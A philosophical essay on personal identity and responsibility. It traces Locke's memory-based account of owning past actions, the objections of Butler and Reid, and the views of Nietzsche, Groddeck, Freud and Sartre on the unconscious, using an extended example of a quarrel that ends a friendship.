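# Personal identity and whose choice it is: the self as organism, unconscious mind or causal process

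## What it means for a choice to be one's own

Personal identity, as a field of philosophy, concerns what people are and what makes someone the same person over time. The philosophy of action concerns the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in or to them. Any claim that a choice was someone's own draws on both, because it assumes some view of what that person is and of how the choice came from them. If the claim comes up years later, in a courtroom or an old grievance, it also assumes that the person now held responsible is the same person who made the choice.

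Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, lists several uses of the noun "self". It can mean the very thing that one is, one's character, whatever is most important in oneself, or an inner agent supposed to be in control. Cognitive scientists also use it for a person's mental picture of himself or herself. Someone who says "that wasn't my real self" after losing his temper is talking about his character, not denying that he was the one who shouted. Madden keeps to the first use, the thing that one is. Disputes about choice can't be limited to that use, because much of the disagreement is over whether a choice belongs more to some inner part of a person than to the rest.

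### Three questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) calls "What are we?" the nature question. Many true answers to it are unhelpful. As Madden points out, we live in the solar system, but we can't learn from that whether we have material parts or which changes we could survive. Descartes's and Hume's answers do bear on such questions. Descartes held that each of us is a simple immaterial soul, and Hume held that each of us is a bundle of causally related perceptions.

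The "are" in the question means strict identity. A statue and the lump of bronze it is made of fill the same space, but some philosophers count them as two things, since the lump could outlast the statue. In the same way, a philosopher can hold that a person coincides with a human animal without being that animal. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke defined a *person* as a being that can reason and think of itself as the same thinker at different times. An *organism* here is the whole living human animal, including everything in it that never becomes conscious. Locke's definition would include a reasoning alien but excludes a patient in a permanent vegetative state, who is still a living human organism.

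The persistence question asks what makes a being at one time and a being at a later time the same being. "The same" here means *numerical identity*, which is being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two copies of a novel may match exactly and still be two books. A bicycle left in the rain for ten winters may look nothing like it did in the shop, but it is still the same bicycle. Numerical identity doesn't come in degrees, as likeness does. It is also transitive, so if the child is the student and the student is the pensioner, then the child is the pensioner. When a woman says that her husband has not been the same man since the war, she means that he has changed, not that he is numerically a different person.

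An answer to the nature question usually limits the answers to the persistence question, but not every true description of a person does. A teenager, for example, will stop being a teenager without ceasing to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) calls such labels "phase sortals" and reports that some philosophers count "person" as one. On their view, a human being becomes a person and may later stop being one while continuing to exist.

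The agency question, which can arise about a single moment, is which of the events inside a person count as that person's doing. A woman sits in an auction room. Her heart beats, her pupils narrow under the lights, a tune starts up in her head, and she raises her hand to bid for a clock. Only the last is clearly something she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out the standard theory, on which an action is behaviour that the agent's own mental states cause. In the simplest version, the causes are a desire and a belief. She wants the clock and believes that raising her hand will help her get it, and together these cause her hand to go up.

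However, causes of the right general sort are not enough. In *Agency and Alienation*, the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby discusses a well-known problem case. A man tries to raise his arm, and a neuroscientist intervenes somewhere between the trying and the movement. The arm would not have gone up had the man not tried, but if anybody raised it, the neuroscientist did. On Hornsby's account, someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it, if in trying she exercises her capacity to raise it at will, and if the arm rises because she tries. Hornsby concedes that this is circular, since the capacity to raise an arm already contains the notion that needed explaining. But it does exclude the neuroscientist case, as well as anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury in which a hand moves against the patient's will.

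A single episode can begin as something that happens to a person and become something the person does. In *Responses to Critics*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (2014) describes someone who is crying uncontrollably, then gets a hold of himself and settles down to have a good cry. The person and the grief are the same throughout, but Velleman counts only the second stretch of crying as an action, because it expresses the person's awareness of the grief as well as the grief itself.

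Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. If a person is a living organism, the heartbeat and the bid are both events in that organism's life, but this doesn't explain why only the bid is an action. Or take a woman who at twenty-five promises to repay a friend's loan. By fifty she has lost her religion, changed her politics and come to think the purchase was idiotic. The promise may still bind her, and on the ordinary view she is numerically the same person who made it, despite these changes. But being the same person doesn't make her responsible for everything her body has done. If a skidding car once threw her through a shop window, she is the same woman whose body broke the glass, but breaking it was not her action.

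### Owning an act and answering for it

It is easy to use "own" without noticing in a weak sense, in which an experience is a person's own simply because that person has it. Madden compares experiences with the grin of the Cheshire Cat in Lewis Carroll's story, which remains after the cat has gone. The scene is absurd because a grin needs something that grins, and on a traditional view an experience similarly needs an experiencer, though people have doubted this for just as long. In this weak sense, a passing wish to slap somebody is a person's own, and so is a headache, which nobody deserves blame merely for having.

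A person has *ownership* of an action when it is their own in the stronger sense that praise and blame require. A passenger who stamps on a stranger's foot out of spite owns that action, but not if a lurch of the bus brings her foot down in the same place with the same force.

What people loosely call responsibility includes both attributability and accountability. An action is *attributable* to someone when it shows something about that person. If a man at a retirement party slips out of the room each time somebody starts to praise his colleague, his leaving shows envy, though he has broken no rule and perhaps owes nobody an explanation. Someone is *accountable* for an action when they are liable to answer or be punished for it. Accountability often goes with attributability but can occur without it. For example, a mother may have to answer for the window her son broke with a football, although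 his kick shows nothing about her.

*Personal Identity and Ethics* starts from the natural thought that we may hold someone responsible for a past action only if he or she is numerically identical to the person who performed it. Identity is then necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, as the broken shop window shows. The same entry notes that most writers on the subject since Locke have also judged theories of persistence partly by how well they fit the practice of holding people responsible. A philosopher can instead answer the question of persistence without considering responsibility, and then look elsewhere for what makes a person answerable.

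*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true and a customer in a café orders tea, then she orders tea in every possible world with exactly the same past and laws. *Compatibilism* is the view that free and responsible choice is possible even if determinism is true. A compatibilist may say that she chose freely because she wanted tea, ordered it for that reason, and would have ordered coffee had she preferred it. An incompatibilist replies that if her order was fixed before she was born, she did not choose freely, whatever she wanted.

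### The quarrel

Velleman's *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (*Mind*, 1992) contains a case that is hard to describe in these terms without taking sides. A man meets an old friend to settle a small difference. As they talk, his remarks grow sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that he had already decided, without knowing it, to end the friendship.

The man's resolution was the kind of mental state that the standard theory cites as a cause of action, so by that test the break seems to be his doing. It is odd, though, that he did not know his aim, because agents normally have some immediate awareness of what they are doing and what they are aiming at. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this "knowledge without observation", according to an older entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The man in the quarrel had to work out his aim afterwards, much as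 an onlooker might have done. Ferrero, in *Action*, holds that when purposive behaviour is automatic and lacks awareness beyond a certain point, it is not fully intentional and is closer to the agency of other animals.

It isn't obvious that the quarrel lies beyond that point. The man knew that he was talking to his friend, and he was not like a patient whose hand moves against her will. But he did not know that he was carrying out a decision to break with his friend. He presumably knew what he was doing under the description "answering his friend", but not under the description "ending the friendship". Anyone who says the act was his has to say under which description, and anyone who denies it has to explain why ignorance of one's own purpose should matter so much when the purpose was there and had its effect.

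Hornsby takes three examples of agents from Velleman's article. One explains her behaviour by saying that it was her resentment speaking and not she. Another is an addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, and the third is a person whom depression or fatigue has left without motivation. Unlike the passenger on the lurching bus, they all act, but their part in what they do seems less than full. Velleman calls the full-blooded kind of agency "agency par excellence", and he thinks that explaining behaviour as caused by beliefs and desires leaves it out. He describes the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", and his solution is to add a further mental state that plays the agent's part. Hornsby thinks that he is looking in the wrong place. In her view the agent is the human being, and someone who acts from a desire she regrets falls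 short of an ideal of self-control or self-understanding, but no single ingredient is missing from inside her.

Even if the past had not determined the quarrel, and the evening could have gone either way, it would still be unclear whether the man had decided to end the friendship before the meeting or whether that resolve had merely formed in him. Compatibilists say that people act freely when their own desires govern what they do, but this does not readily settle which desires are their own in the relevant sense. The man seems to have had a wish to mend the friendship as well as a resolve to end it.

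Velleman's article ends the case with the man's discovery, but the case can be extended. Twenty years later, the former friend asks the man to answer for what happened. He might say "I didn't know what I was doing", which is about that evening. If it is a good excuse now, it was a good excuse the next morning. He might instead say "I'm not the man I was", which is about the years since, and which he could not seriously have said the next morning. This could mean that his character has changed or, much more boldly, that he is not numerically the person who quarrelled. Either reply might succeed where the other fails. We can vary how much he remembers of the evening and how far he has changed, since some accounts of personal identity give those facts great weight.

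Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the "I" that acted, or failed to act, in a case like this. One is the conscious mind, which came intending to settle a difference. Another is the chain of psychological states, such as memories, intentions and character traits, that links the man at the table with the man twenty years on. Some philosophers look to the motives a person endorses, which may not have included the resentment. Others look to the unconscious, where the resolution was at work before he knew of it. The "I" could also be the living organism, whose life includes the anger as much as the heartbeat, or a causal process that has no separate owner. Some of these views are compatible because they answer different questions, some about a person's nature and others about agency. A person might be an organism and yet own only those actions that come from motives he or she endorses.

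## Locke and his critics on owning past actions (1694–1785)

Locke thought a person has to answer for a past action only if he can be conscious of having done it. He argued for this in *Of Identity and Diversity* (1694), a chapter he added to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, he wrote it only after his correspondent William Molyneux encouraged him.

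The problem behind the chapter is partly religious. Christians of Locke's time expected God to raise the dead and judge them for what they had done in life. The judgment would be just only if the people who rose were the ones who had done the deeds, but it is hard to say what would make them the same people. A dead body rots, and its matter can pass into grass, sheep and other people, so two of the risen might have a claim to the same particles. The soul was also an uncertain basis for identity, since Locke believed that nobody knew what sort of substance does the thinking in us. He thought it was more probably an immaterial soul, but allowed that God could have given matter the power to think. His account of personal identity works on either view.

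### Man and person

Locke says we have to settle what kind of thing something is before asking whether it is still the same thing. A mass of atoms stops being the same mass once it loses a single atom. An oak that grows from a sapling and later has its branches cut off is still the same oak, because one life continues in it while its matter changes. The same is true of a horse and of what Locke calls a "man", meaning the living human animal.

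Being a man in this sense does not depend on having reason. Locke retells a story about an old parrot in Brazil that gave sensible answers to a prince's questions. If the story were true, he thinks, people would call the bird a very intelligent parrot, not a man. A creature of human shape with no more reason than a cat would still be a man, though a dull one. Locke defines a person as a being that can think of itself as the same thinker at different times, so the parrot might be a person, though the dull man would not be.

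Man and person normally go together, and Locke admits that everyday speech treats the words as equivalent. To separate them he imagines that a prince's soul moves into the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left, and that it brings along the prince's awareness of everything he has done. Everyone would see, he says, that the result is the same person as the prince, and accountable only for what the prince did. But he would be the same man as the cobbler, and the same cobbler to everybody except himself. (Later philosophers prefer to tell the story with a brain transplant.)

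The soul matters in this case only because it carries the consciousness. If a man alive today had the soul that was in Nestor at the siege of Troy, but was conscious of nothing Nestor did, Locke thinks he would no more be Nestor than if his body contained a few of Nestor's atoms. Catharine Trotter Cockburn, who published a defence of Locke in 1702, explained that he invented these cases to distinguish the concepts and did not believe that people actually swap bodies.

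### How a past action becomes one's own

Locke holds that nobody can think, feel or will anything without being aware of doing so. A man chopping wood is aware that he is chopping, and so counts the chopping as his own action. When he recalls it years later, he has the same consciousness of it that he had at first. He therefore owns the past action "just upon the same ground and for the same reason" as he owns what he is doing now, however much time has passed. If Locke were conscious of having seen Noah's flood in the way he was conscious of having seen the Thames overflow last winter, he would be the same self who saw the flood. If he were conscious of having done something a thousand years ago, he would be as justly accountable for it as for what he did a moment ago.

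Locke calls "person" a forensic term, one used in courts and judgment to assign actions, and the credit or blame for them, to somebody. It applies only to intelligent agents who can be subject to a law and can be happy or miserable, and a conscious being inevitably cares which it will be. Locke asks how suffering now for a deed in an earlier life would differ from having been created miserable, if the sufferer could never become conscious of having done it, since to him the pain would have no connection with anything he had done.

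This is a good argument against punishing people who cannot understand why they are suffering. It less clearly shows that they didn't do the deed, since a man may be baffled by his punishment and still have done what he is being punished for.

### Sleep, lost memory and drink

Locke's account has some odd consequences, which he accepts. If Socrates has thoughts in his sleep that he is never conscious of when awake, Socrates asleep and Socrates awake are two persons. Punishing the waking Socrates for the sleeping one's thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his identical twin did.

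Someone who has permanently forgotten part of his life may still say "I did those things, though I have forgotten them". Locke replies that "I" here refers only to the man, and that the same man did them but not the same person. In support, he notes that courts do not punish a sane man for what he did when mad, and that English speakers describe a madman as "not himself" or "beside himself".

The law fits Locke's view less well on drunkenness. Courts did punish a man for what he had done when drunk, even if he remembered none of it, and they treated sleepwalkers in the same way. Locke's explanation is that a court can prove the man did the deed, but the man can't prove that he has no consciousness of it. Since judges can't reliably tell real ignorance from pretence, Locke thinks they are right to refuse the plea. But he thinks it reasonable to believe that on Judgment Day, when God lays open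 the secrets of all hearts, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

A court that jails a drunkard who truly can't remember his crime may therefore be punishing the wrong person, although it acts justly given what it can know. A reliable test of memory would remove Locke's reason for punishing him, but it is hard to believe that he should then go free. He was awake when he threw the bottle, and he may remember deciding to spend the evening drinking. His only excuse is that he has since forgotten what he did. The sleepwalker has a better excuse, because he may not have known what he was doing at the time, but Locke's test treats them alike. Locke also doesn't explain why courts should accept a plea of madness, which people can fake too.

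### Butler's objection

The clergyman Joseph Butler replied to Locke in a short dissertation on personal identity in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He grants that people know by consciousness that they are the same as they were. Someone who compares himself now with himself twenty years ago sees at once that they are the same self. But Butler denies that consciousness makes them the same. To be conscious of being identical with a past self, one must already be identical with it, just as knowledge requires a truth to be known and can't create that truth.

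The objection is easiest to follow with false memories. Suppose two women both seem to remember locking up a shop on the night of a burglary. One of them did lock it. The other was at home, but has heard the story so often that she now pictures herself turning the key. If seeming to remember were enough to make someone the person who locked up, both women would be that person. So the memory has to be real, and only the first woman's is. The natural way to explain this difference is that only she was the person who locked the door. But anyone who explains it that way has used identity to decide what counts as a memory, and so can't use memory to explain identity.

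Locke anticipated some of this. He says he can't rule out that a mind might represent another agent's action to itself as its own, and he trusts God's goodness to prevent such a "fatal error" from bringing punishment on the wrong being. But if this would be an error, who did the deed must be a separate fact from who seems to remember doing it. Ayers, a historian of philosophy, points out that Leibniz made much the same objection before Butler did.

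Two later followers of Locke, Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit, answered by replacing memory with "quasi-memory", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity and ethics. A person quasi-remembers an experience if somebody had it and it caused the present memory in the right sort of way. The person remembering need not be the person who had the experience. The woman who locked the shop meets this definition, but the other woman does not, because no experience of locking it caused her mental picture. This seems to remove the circle, as long as "the right sort of way" can be explained without mentioning identity.

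Quasi-memory doesn't answer another of Butler's complaints, that if Locke were right, nobody would have done anything except what he can remember. Butler says that remembering or forgetting an action can't change which living being did it. He suspects that Locke moved from the truth that being a person now requires consciousness of what one is now doing and feeling to the falsehood that being the person who did something long ago requires present consciousness of that action. Butler holds that a person is the same substance throughout, and that trying to define this sameness would only confuse matters. His view fits the ordinary belief that people did many things they have forgotten, but it doesn't explain what being the same person consists in.

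### Reid's brave officer

Thomas Reid agreed with Butler's dissertation completely. Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), adds a story in three stages:

1. A boy robs an orchard, and he gets a flogging for it at school.
2. The boy becomes a brave officer, who captures an enemy standard in his first campaign. He remembers the flogging.
3. The officer becomes a general. He remembers capturing the standard but has completely lost the memory of the flogging.

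By Locke's test, the officer is the same person as the boy because he remembers the flogging, and the general is the same person as the officer because he remembers taking the standard. Identity is transitive, so the general is the same person as the boy. But the general does not remember the flogging, so Locke's test also implies that he is not the same person as the boy, which is a contradiction. Identity can't consist in memory, because memory, as this case shows, is not transitive.

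The contradiction depends on taking memory to be both necessary and sufficient for being the same person. Jonathan Bennett, who prepared a modernised text of Reid, thinks this is uncharitable. He suggests that Locke may have meant only that memory is sufficient, and assumed that identity is transitive, in which case the general is the same person as the boy. This is hard to reconcile with Locke's statements that a person owns past actions as far as consciousness reaches "and no further", and that if a man has lost his memory of his actions, a different person did them.

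Reid thought that Locke had confused personal identity with the evidence for it. Memory is how someone knows that he did a thing, Reid writes, "but I might have done it, though I did not remember it" (quoted in Speaks 2006, *Thomas Reid on personal identity*). Reid also knew who had given birth to him, though he did not remember his birth.

Another of his objections is weaker. Consciousness changes from moment to moment, he says, so if identity consisted in consciousness, no one would be the same person for any two moments and no one would be responsible for anything. But Locke needs only a relation between the later awareness of an action and the earlier one, not a single unchanging act of consciousness. Locke himself says that remembering an action is not the same individual act as the original awareness of it.

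### Chains of memory and just punishment

Weinberg (2011), in *Locke on Personal Identity*, dates the standard answer to the brave officer objection to the early 1950s. On this answer, the general need not remember the flogging, as long as he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy. A longer life can have more such links. Two chains that share a link form one longer chain, so the relation is transitive. The general is therefore the same person as the boy, and the contradiction is gone. Most later versions also count links other than memory, such as intentions and character traits.

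The chain repairs the logic, but it undoes Locke's argument about punishment. Locke held that punishment should fall on the person who did the deed, and that it is unjust to punish someone for what he cannot be conscious of having done. He could hold both views as long as being the same person meant being able to recall the deed. With the chain, the general is the same person as the boy but still has no consciousness of robbing the orchard. He must answer for the theft if being the same person is enough, but not if Locke was right about the man who suffers for an earlier life.

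A defender of Locke could keep the chain of memories as an account of identity and make recall a separate condition of just punishment. But then being the same person would no longer settle who is accountable, which was Locke's purpose in calling "person" a forensic term. The defender could instead drop the demand for recall and hold the general accountable for stealing the apples as a boy. That view is closer to ordinary opinion, but it is also much closer to Butler's and Reid's views than to Locke's.

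A third way out is to deny that Locke's relation is transitive. Boeker (2016), in *The Role of Appropriation in Locke's Account of Persons and Personal Identity*, lists J. L. Mackie, Galen Strawson and Matthew Stuart among those who read him this way. On this reading, the officer is accountable for robbing the orchard and the general for taking the standard, but the general is not accountable for robbing the orchard. This is consistent as a rule about who is accountable for what at a given time, since liability can lapse. It is contradictory only if "same person" means numerical identity.

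### Memory or appropriation?

Locke may not have held a memory theory of identity at all. Reid assumed that he did, because he couldn't see how a man could be conscious now of what he did twenty years ago except by remembering it. Margaret Atherton objected in 1983 that Locke says a lot about forgetting, and that people are conscious even when they aren't remembering anything. She compared a person's consciousness to the life of an animal. No one else can have that consciousness, and the person lasts as long as it does.

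Other readers begin from Locke's word "appropriate", which means to make something one's own. Mackie objected that Locke had produced "hardly a theory of personal identity at all", but an account of how someone now comes to count certain past actions as his. Kenneth Winkler, who is more sympathetic, holds that for Locke what a self includes depends on what it appropriates. He says that people can't choose to disown their crimes, because appropriating isn't voluntary and they accept what their consciousness reveals to them. Edmund Law had taken a related view in 1769, arguing that "person" refers to a quality that makes a man a moral agent, and not to a separate thing.

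Weinberg doubts that appropriation gives God a sufficient basis for correcting people's memories. Everybody forgets things, and some people sincerely remember what they never did. If a person's past consists only of what he finds in his own mind, God has no independent standard for restoring the missing memories or correcting the false ones. She thinks Locke needs a consciousness that goes on existing whether or not its owner is aware of all its past, and she points out that he does speak of the self and its consciousness as continuing through time. But Locke says so little about what consciousness is that it is hard to tell whether he had this kind in mind.

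Boeker thinks appropriation and memory needn't be competing explanations. A woman can remember what her sister did without appropriating it, so appropriating takes more than remembering. Boeker compares Locke's political writing, where someone who gathers wild fruit makes it his own by his labour. In her view, appropriation determines which actions belong in the account, and another relation, possibly a psychological one, connects the person who did them with the person now. She also thinks Mackie demanded too much in assuming that a later person must recall everything an earlier one experienced. Nobody becomes a different person by forgetting the colour of the shirt her mother wore last week. Since Locke cared about accountability, it would be more reasonable to require memory only of morally significant experiences and actions. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't help with the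 general or the drunkard, because robbing orchards and throwing bottles are morally significant.

### The quarrel, twenty years on

Twenty years later, the man who ended a friendship without knowing that he had decided to do so might tell his former friend, "I'm not the man I was". By Locke's definitions he is the same man, but he could be a different person. Growing kinder would not make him a different person, because Locke's test takes no account of character. If he remembers making the sharp remarks, they are his, and he is as accountable for them as he was the next morning. If he has permanently forgotten the evening, Locke would say that a different person made them. The friend can't check a claim to have forgotten, any more than a court can check the drunkard's, and may reasonably refuse to believe it.

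Suppose instead that he remembered the evening for ten years, and that he now remembers those ten years but nothing of the evening. He is then in the same position as the general. The chain of memories makes him the person who quarrelled, but it doesn't settle whether he should still take the blame. Butler and Reid would say that he made the remarks whether he remembers them or not, and he could learn this from the friend, just as Reid must have learned from others who his mother was. They seem to be right about the remarks. The friend still has a grievance even though the man has forgotten the evening, but it may be a lot to ask the man to feel remorse for something he has to take on trust.

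It is harder to say whether the decision to end the friendship was his. Locke's test is whether the man can repeat the consciousness he first had of the decision, but he had none until he worked it out later. Locke says that a past thought or action he cannot recollect and make his own by consciousness no more belongs to him, "whether a part of me thought or did it", than if some other being had done it. The man would then own the remarks but not the decision behind them. Locke would probably deny that there was any such decision, because he holds that people always know what they are willing. Butler and Reid can assure the friend that the man at the table is the man now standing in front of him, but they are not much help if the friend also wants to know whether that man or something in him ended the friendship.

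## Nietzsche, Freud and Sartre on the unconscious (1883–1943)

Friedrich Nietzsche, Georg Groddeck and Sigmund Freud all rejected Locke's premise that people are always aware of what they think and will. They thought that much of what motivates people is unconscious, but this can mean several things about the self, which are easily confused.

One possible view is that the unconscious is the whole self and the conscious mind is its instrument. In that case the man in the quarrel did decide to end the friendship, and his belief that he had come to make peace is irrelevant. A more modest claim is that the unconscious is part of the self. Then the resolve to end the friendship and the wish to settle the difference were both his, and he was divided between them. A third possibility is that the unconscious only causes what the self does, as a drug in his wine might have done. Then the resolve made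 him speak more harshly, but it was no more his than the drug would have been.

### The body and the It

In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, whose first part Nietzsche published in 1883, the fictional prophet Zarathustra addresses one speech, *The Despisers of the Body*, to people who think the soul nobler than the body. He tells them that a person is entirely body, and that "soul" is only a name for something in the body. People are proud of the word "I" ("ego" in the older English translation), but he thinks the ego is a plaything of something greater, which he calls the Self. He says that "it dwelleth in thy body, it is thy body".

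Nietzsche comes closest to an argument in a remark about pain. He says that the Self makes the ego suffer, and that the ego then thinks about how to stop the suffering, which is what thinking is for. Much thinking does start this way. A man woken by hunger at night starts thinking about what is in the fridge, and he chose neither the hunger nor, really, the topic. But this shows only that many of the problems we consciously think about arise outside conscious thought, not that their source is the self and the thinker is its tool.

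The hungry man may also remember that he has to fast for a blood test at eight and go back to sleep. Zarathustra would not accept this as a counterexample, because he says that even people who despise the body serve it. In his account, their contempt comes from a Self that can no longer create anything beyond itself and so wants to die. If eating and fasting both count as obeying the body, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against his claim.

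Groddeck, a doctor in Baden-Baden, identified people with the unconscious more directly than anyone else. *The Book of the It* (Groddeck, 1923) presents his views as letters from an invented doctor, Patrik Troll, to a woman friend. Groddeck writes that "I live" expresses only a small and superficial part of the truth, which is that "Man is lived by the It". The It is more than an unconscious mind. He supposes that it comes into being at fertilisation, directs the growth of the egg into skin, bones and brain, and lasts until death. He also believes that it makes people ill for purposes they know nothing about.

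Groddeck's best evidence comes from early childhood. Nobody remembers learning to walk or talk, yet adults still walk and talk the way they learned to then. Locke would say that what a person can never recall is not part of him, whereas Groddeck thinks those forgotten years influence everything a person does. Groddeck also describes how he became a doctor. His father had forbidden his brothers to enter medicine, but one day asked Groddeck whether he would like to. Groddeck took the question as a sign that he ranked above his brothers, and said yes. Stories like this make it plausible that causes people seldom think about can shape their lives, but not that something else is living those lives for them.

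The medical cases are much weaker. Groddeck describes a woman who hoped for a child. Her period was two days late when she fell on a stair and felt a flash of joy at the thought of being rid of the pregnancy. She did not lose it, so he concludes that her It's desire for the child was stronger than its aversion. If she had miscarried, he would have concluded the opposite, because he holds that the It causes every miscarriage.

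Groddeck also claims that a man cannot have sex with a woman unless she in some way consents, and that a woman who fears rape wishes for it. He dismisses her conscious aversion because he thinks it is no evidence about the It. This is false and cruel, and an easy mistake for someone who identifies a woman with an It that he thinks he can read better than she can. Even if she did have such an unconscious wish, her refusal would mean that she did not consent. Any account of whose choice it was has to let her conscious decision settle this, and Groddeck's can't.

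Groddeck did not always press the claim. Lawrence Durrell's essay on him quotes him as saying that he regards the It "not as a truth" but as a useful tool in work and in life. A doctor may find it useful to treat patients as if an It were living them, but that would not show that the patients are that It.

### What Freud took and what he changed

In *The Ego and the Id*, Freud (1923) borrowed Groddeck's term *das Es*, "the It", which English translators turned into "the id". Freud wrote that everybody has had the impression of being lived by unknown forces, though it may not have overwhelmed them "to the exclusion of all others". He made the id one region of the mind and added another, *das Ich*, "the I" or ego, which is the part of the id that contact with the outside world has modified. The ego normally controls movement and stands for reason and common sense, while the id contains the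 passions.

Freud compares the ego to a rider on a stronger horse. Often the rider can stay on only by guiding the horse where it already wants to go, and the ego likewise carries out the id's will "as if it were its own". This is close to Groddeck's view, but Freud's rider sometimes holds the horse back. The comparison also exaggerates the separation between ego and id, because on Freud's account the ego merges into the id at its lower edge.

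Freud also held that part of the ego is unconscious. A patient in analysis says whatever comes into his head, and Freud noticed that the ideas stop coming as they get near something the patient has repressed, that is, shut out of consciousness. The patient is resisting without knowing it. Freud reasoned that the resistance must come from the ego, since the ego did the repressing, and that this part of the ego must therefore be unconscious. He thought that conscience was also unconscious in some patients, who behaved as though they felt guilty but were not aware of any guilt. For Freud, then, the unconscious includes some of a person's highest faculties as well as the passions.

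Freud believes in unconscious ideas because some ideas produce the effects of ordinary thoughts without becoming conscious, and because analysis can remove the force opposing them and make them conscious. He says this makes the theory "irrefutable", which is too strong, because a patient may come to believe something the analyst has suggested that was never true of him. But if Freud is right about his patients, they support the claim that the unconscious is part of the self, because the thoughts a patient recovers are recognisably thoughts and the force that kept them out of consciousness was also his own.

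### Owning a dream

People have long disagreed about whether a dream can reflect badly on the dreamer, for example when a man dreams that he is cheerfully choosing a tie for his brother's funeral after a plane crash. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), Freud quotes a writer named Haffner, who says that dreams can be neither virtuous nor sinful, because in sleep our thoughts and will lose touch with what gives life its reality. Haffner still thinks people have a duty to cleanse their minds before bed, since they can bring on a sinful dream indirectly.

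In that book, according to Silva (2020) in *Apuntes sobre la responsabilidad moral por el contenido de los sueños*, Freud recalled a Roman emperor who beheaded a subject for dreaming of killing him. Freud himself thought it better to acquit dreams and to judge people by what they do and consciously profess.

Freud sounds much stricter in a short 1925 note on moral responsibility for the content of dreams, where he writes, "Obviously one must hold oneself responsible for the evil impulses of one's dreams" (translation quoted in Fraiberg 1961). Fraiberg was correcting Philip Rieff, who had cited the same note for the view that we can't be held responsible for such impulses.

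Freud's main reason for holding people responsible for their dreams is that, unless alien spirits sent the dream, its content is part of the dreamer's own being. By content he means the dream "rightly understood", so the dreamer may have to own a wish other than the one on the surface. Freud also argues from consistency. Anyone who sorts his impulses into good and bad has to take responsibility for both, so he can't claim his tender dreams and disclaim his murderous ones. Freud also asks what else a person could do with such impulses. Silva relates this to Freud's remarks on obsessional patients, who feel guilty about impulses they don't know they have. Disowning the impulses would not spare them the guilt, and would leave them understanding that guilt even less.

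If the man replies that the wish belongs to his id and that *he* is his ego, Freud's answer is that he has not accepted the findings of psychoanalysis. Other people's complaints and disturbances in his own conduct may teach him that what he disowns is in him and sometimes acts from him. James Strachey, who edited the English edition of Freud, points out that Freud uses *Ich* both for one part of the mind and for a person's self as a whole, perhaps including the body, and that the note of 1925 clearly distinguishes the two. The man's excuse is true if "I" means the part, but his brother, if he hears about the dream, will want to know about the whole person.

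The remark about alien spirits isn't enough to show that the wish is the man's own, though. His gallstones don't come from a spirit either, and they are in him and have effects, but they are not his in the way his actions are. A wish is different because it has an aim, which can combine with his other aims and show in how he treats his brother. On Freud's theory, he also plays some part in not knowing about the wish, since his own ego keeps it out of consciousness.

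That may be enough to make the wish attributable to him, but not to make him accountable for it. This distinction makes the note compatible with the earlier verdict on the emperor. Silva thinks Freud was not making a moral demand. The note uses the German verb *muss*, which Silva takes to express necessity, whereas Freud's later slogan "where id was, there ego shall be" uses the more imperative *soll*. On this reading, Freud is reporting that people can't help holding themselves responsible. That fits the obsessional patients, but it leaves Freud with a poor argument, because someone can be unable to stop feeling guilty and still be innocent. It also fits badly with the point about good and bad impulses, where "must" seems to mean that consistency requires it.

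### Sartre's censor

Jean-Paul Sartre's objection to Freud, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), begins with lying. A liar knows the truth and hides it from somebody else, but people who deceive themselves hide it from themselves, so it seems that they must both know it and not know it. Freud's theory appears to remove the puzzle by dividing the mind into an id that contains the truth, an ego that is ignorant of it, and a censor that decides what may pass between them.

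Sartre then asks who is resisting when a patient grows evasive just as the analyst gets close. It can't be the conscious ego, he says, because the ego knows no more than the analyst about what is hidden. Nor can it be the repressed wish, which is pushing towards consciousness. Only the censor is left, and since it lets through hunger and many harmless desires, it must be able to tell them apart from the forbidden ones. Sartre holds that all knowing involves being conscious of knowing. The censor must therefore be aware of the wish in order to keep it from awareness, so the same self-deception recurs within the censor.

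Sartre does not consider an answer available from Freud's *The Ego and the Id* (1923), that the resistance comes from an unconscious part of the ego. Even if the censor is located there, it still has to pick out the wishes it represses. Freud and Sartre therefore disagree about whether anything in a person can pick out a wish without being conscious of it.

The usual reply is that part of a person can sort things without knowing what they are as a person would. A woman with a cracked molar may chew on the other side for a month before she notices. Something in her registers the twinges and steers the food away, without having to know that she has a cracked molar or that she is putting off the dentist. In the same way, her attention could move away from a thought that begins to cause anxiety before she has finished thinking it. Even the disguises in dreams might not need a designer. If a wish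 comes up in many versions and the alarming ones fade, the rest will look harmless.

This is a good answer to Sartre's claim that a censor is impossible without conscious knowledge. It is less convincing when the self-deception is clever. A man who won't admit how much he drinks may buy his wine at four shops, with a sensible reason for each. He seems to be keeping track of what a single shopkeeper would notice, so it is more natural to say that he half knows how much he drinks.

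Sartre thinks people are conscious of much that they have never reflected on. Someone counting cigarettes need not be thinking about his counting, but he can say at once what he is doing if asked. Freud's patients can't do that, and neither could the man in the quarrel, who would have said he was settling a small difference. Freud had met a similar suggestion, that the unconscious is only what people barely notice. He replied that "a consciousness of which one knows nothing" seemed to him more absurd than an unconscious thought. He added that when patients finally attend to such a thought, they often find it alien and disavow it.

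Sartre also relies on case reports by Wilhelm Stekel, a Viennese analyst, about women who described themselves as frigid. Stekel thought they deliberately kept their minds off pleasure during sex, for example by going over the household accounts. Part of the evidence is that husbands reported signs of pleasure that their wives denied. Sartre rejects the idea of an It, but here he overrules women's accounts of themselves much as Groddeck did. A bodily response doesn't prove that a woman is lying about what she felt.

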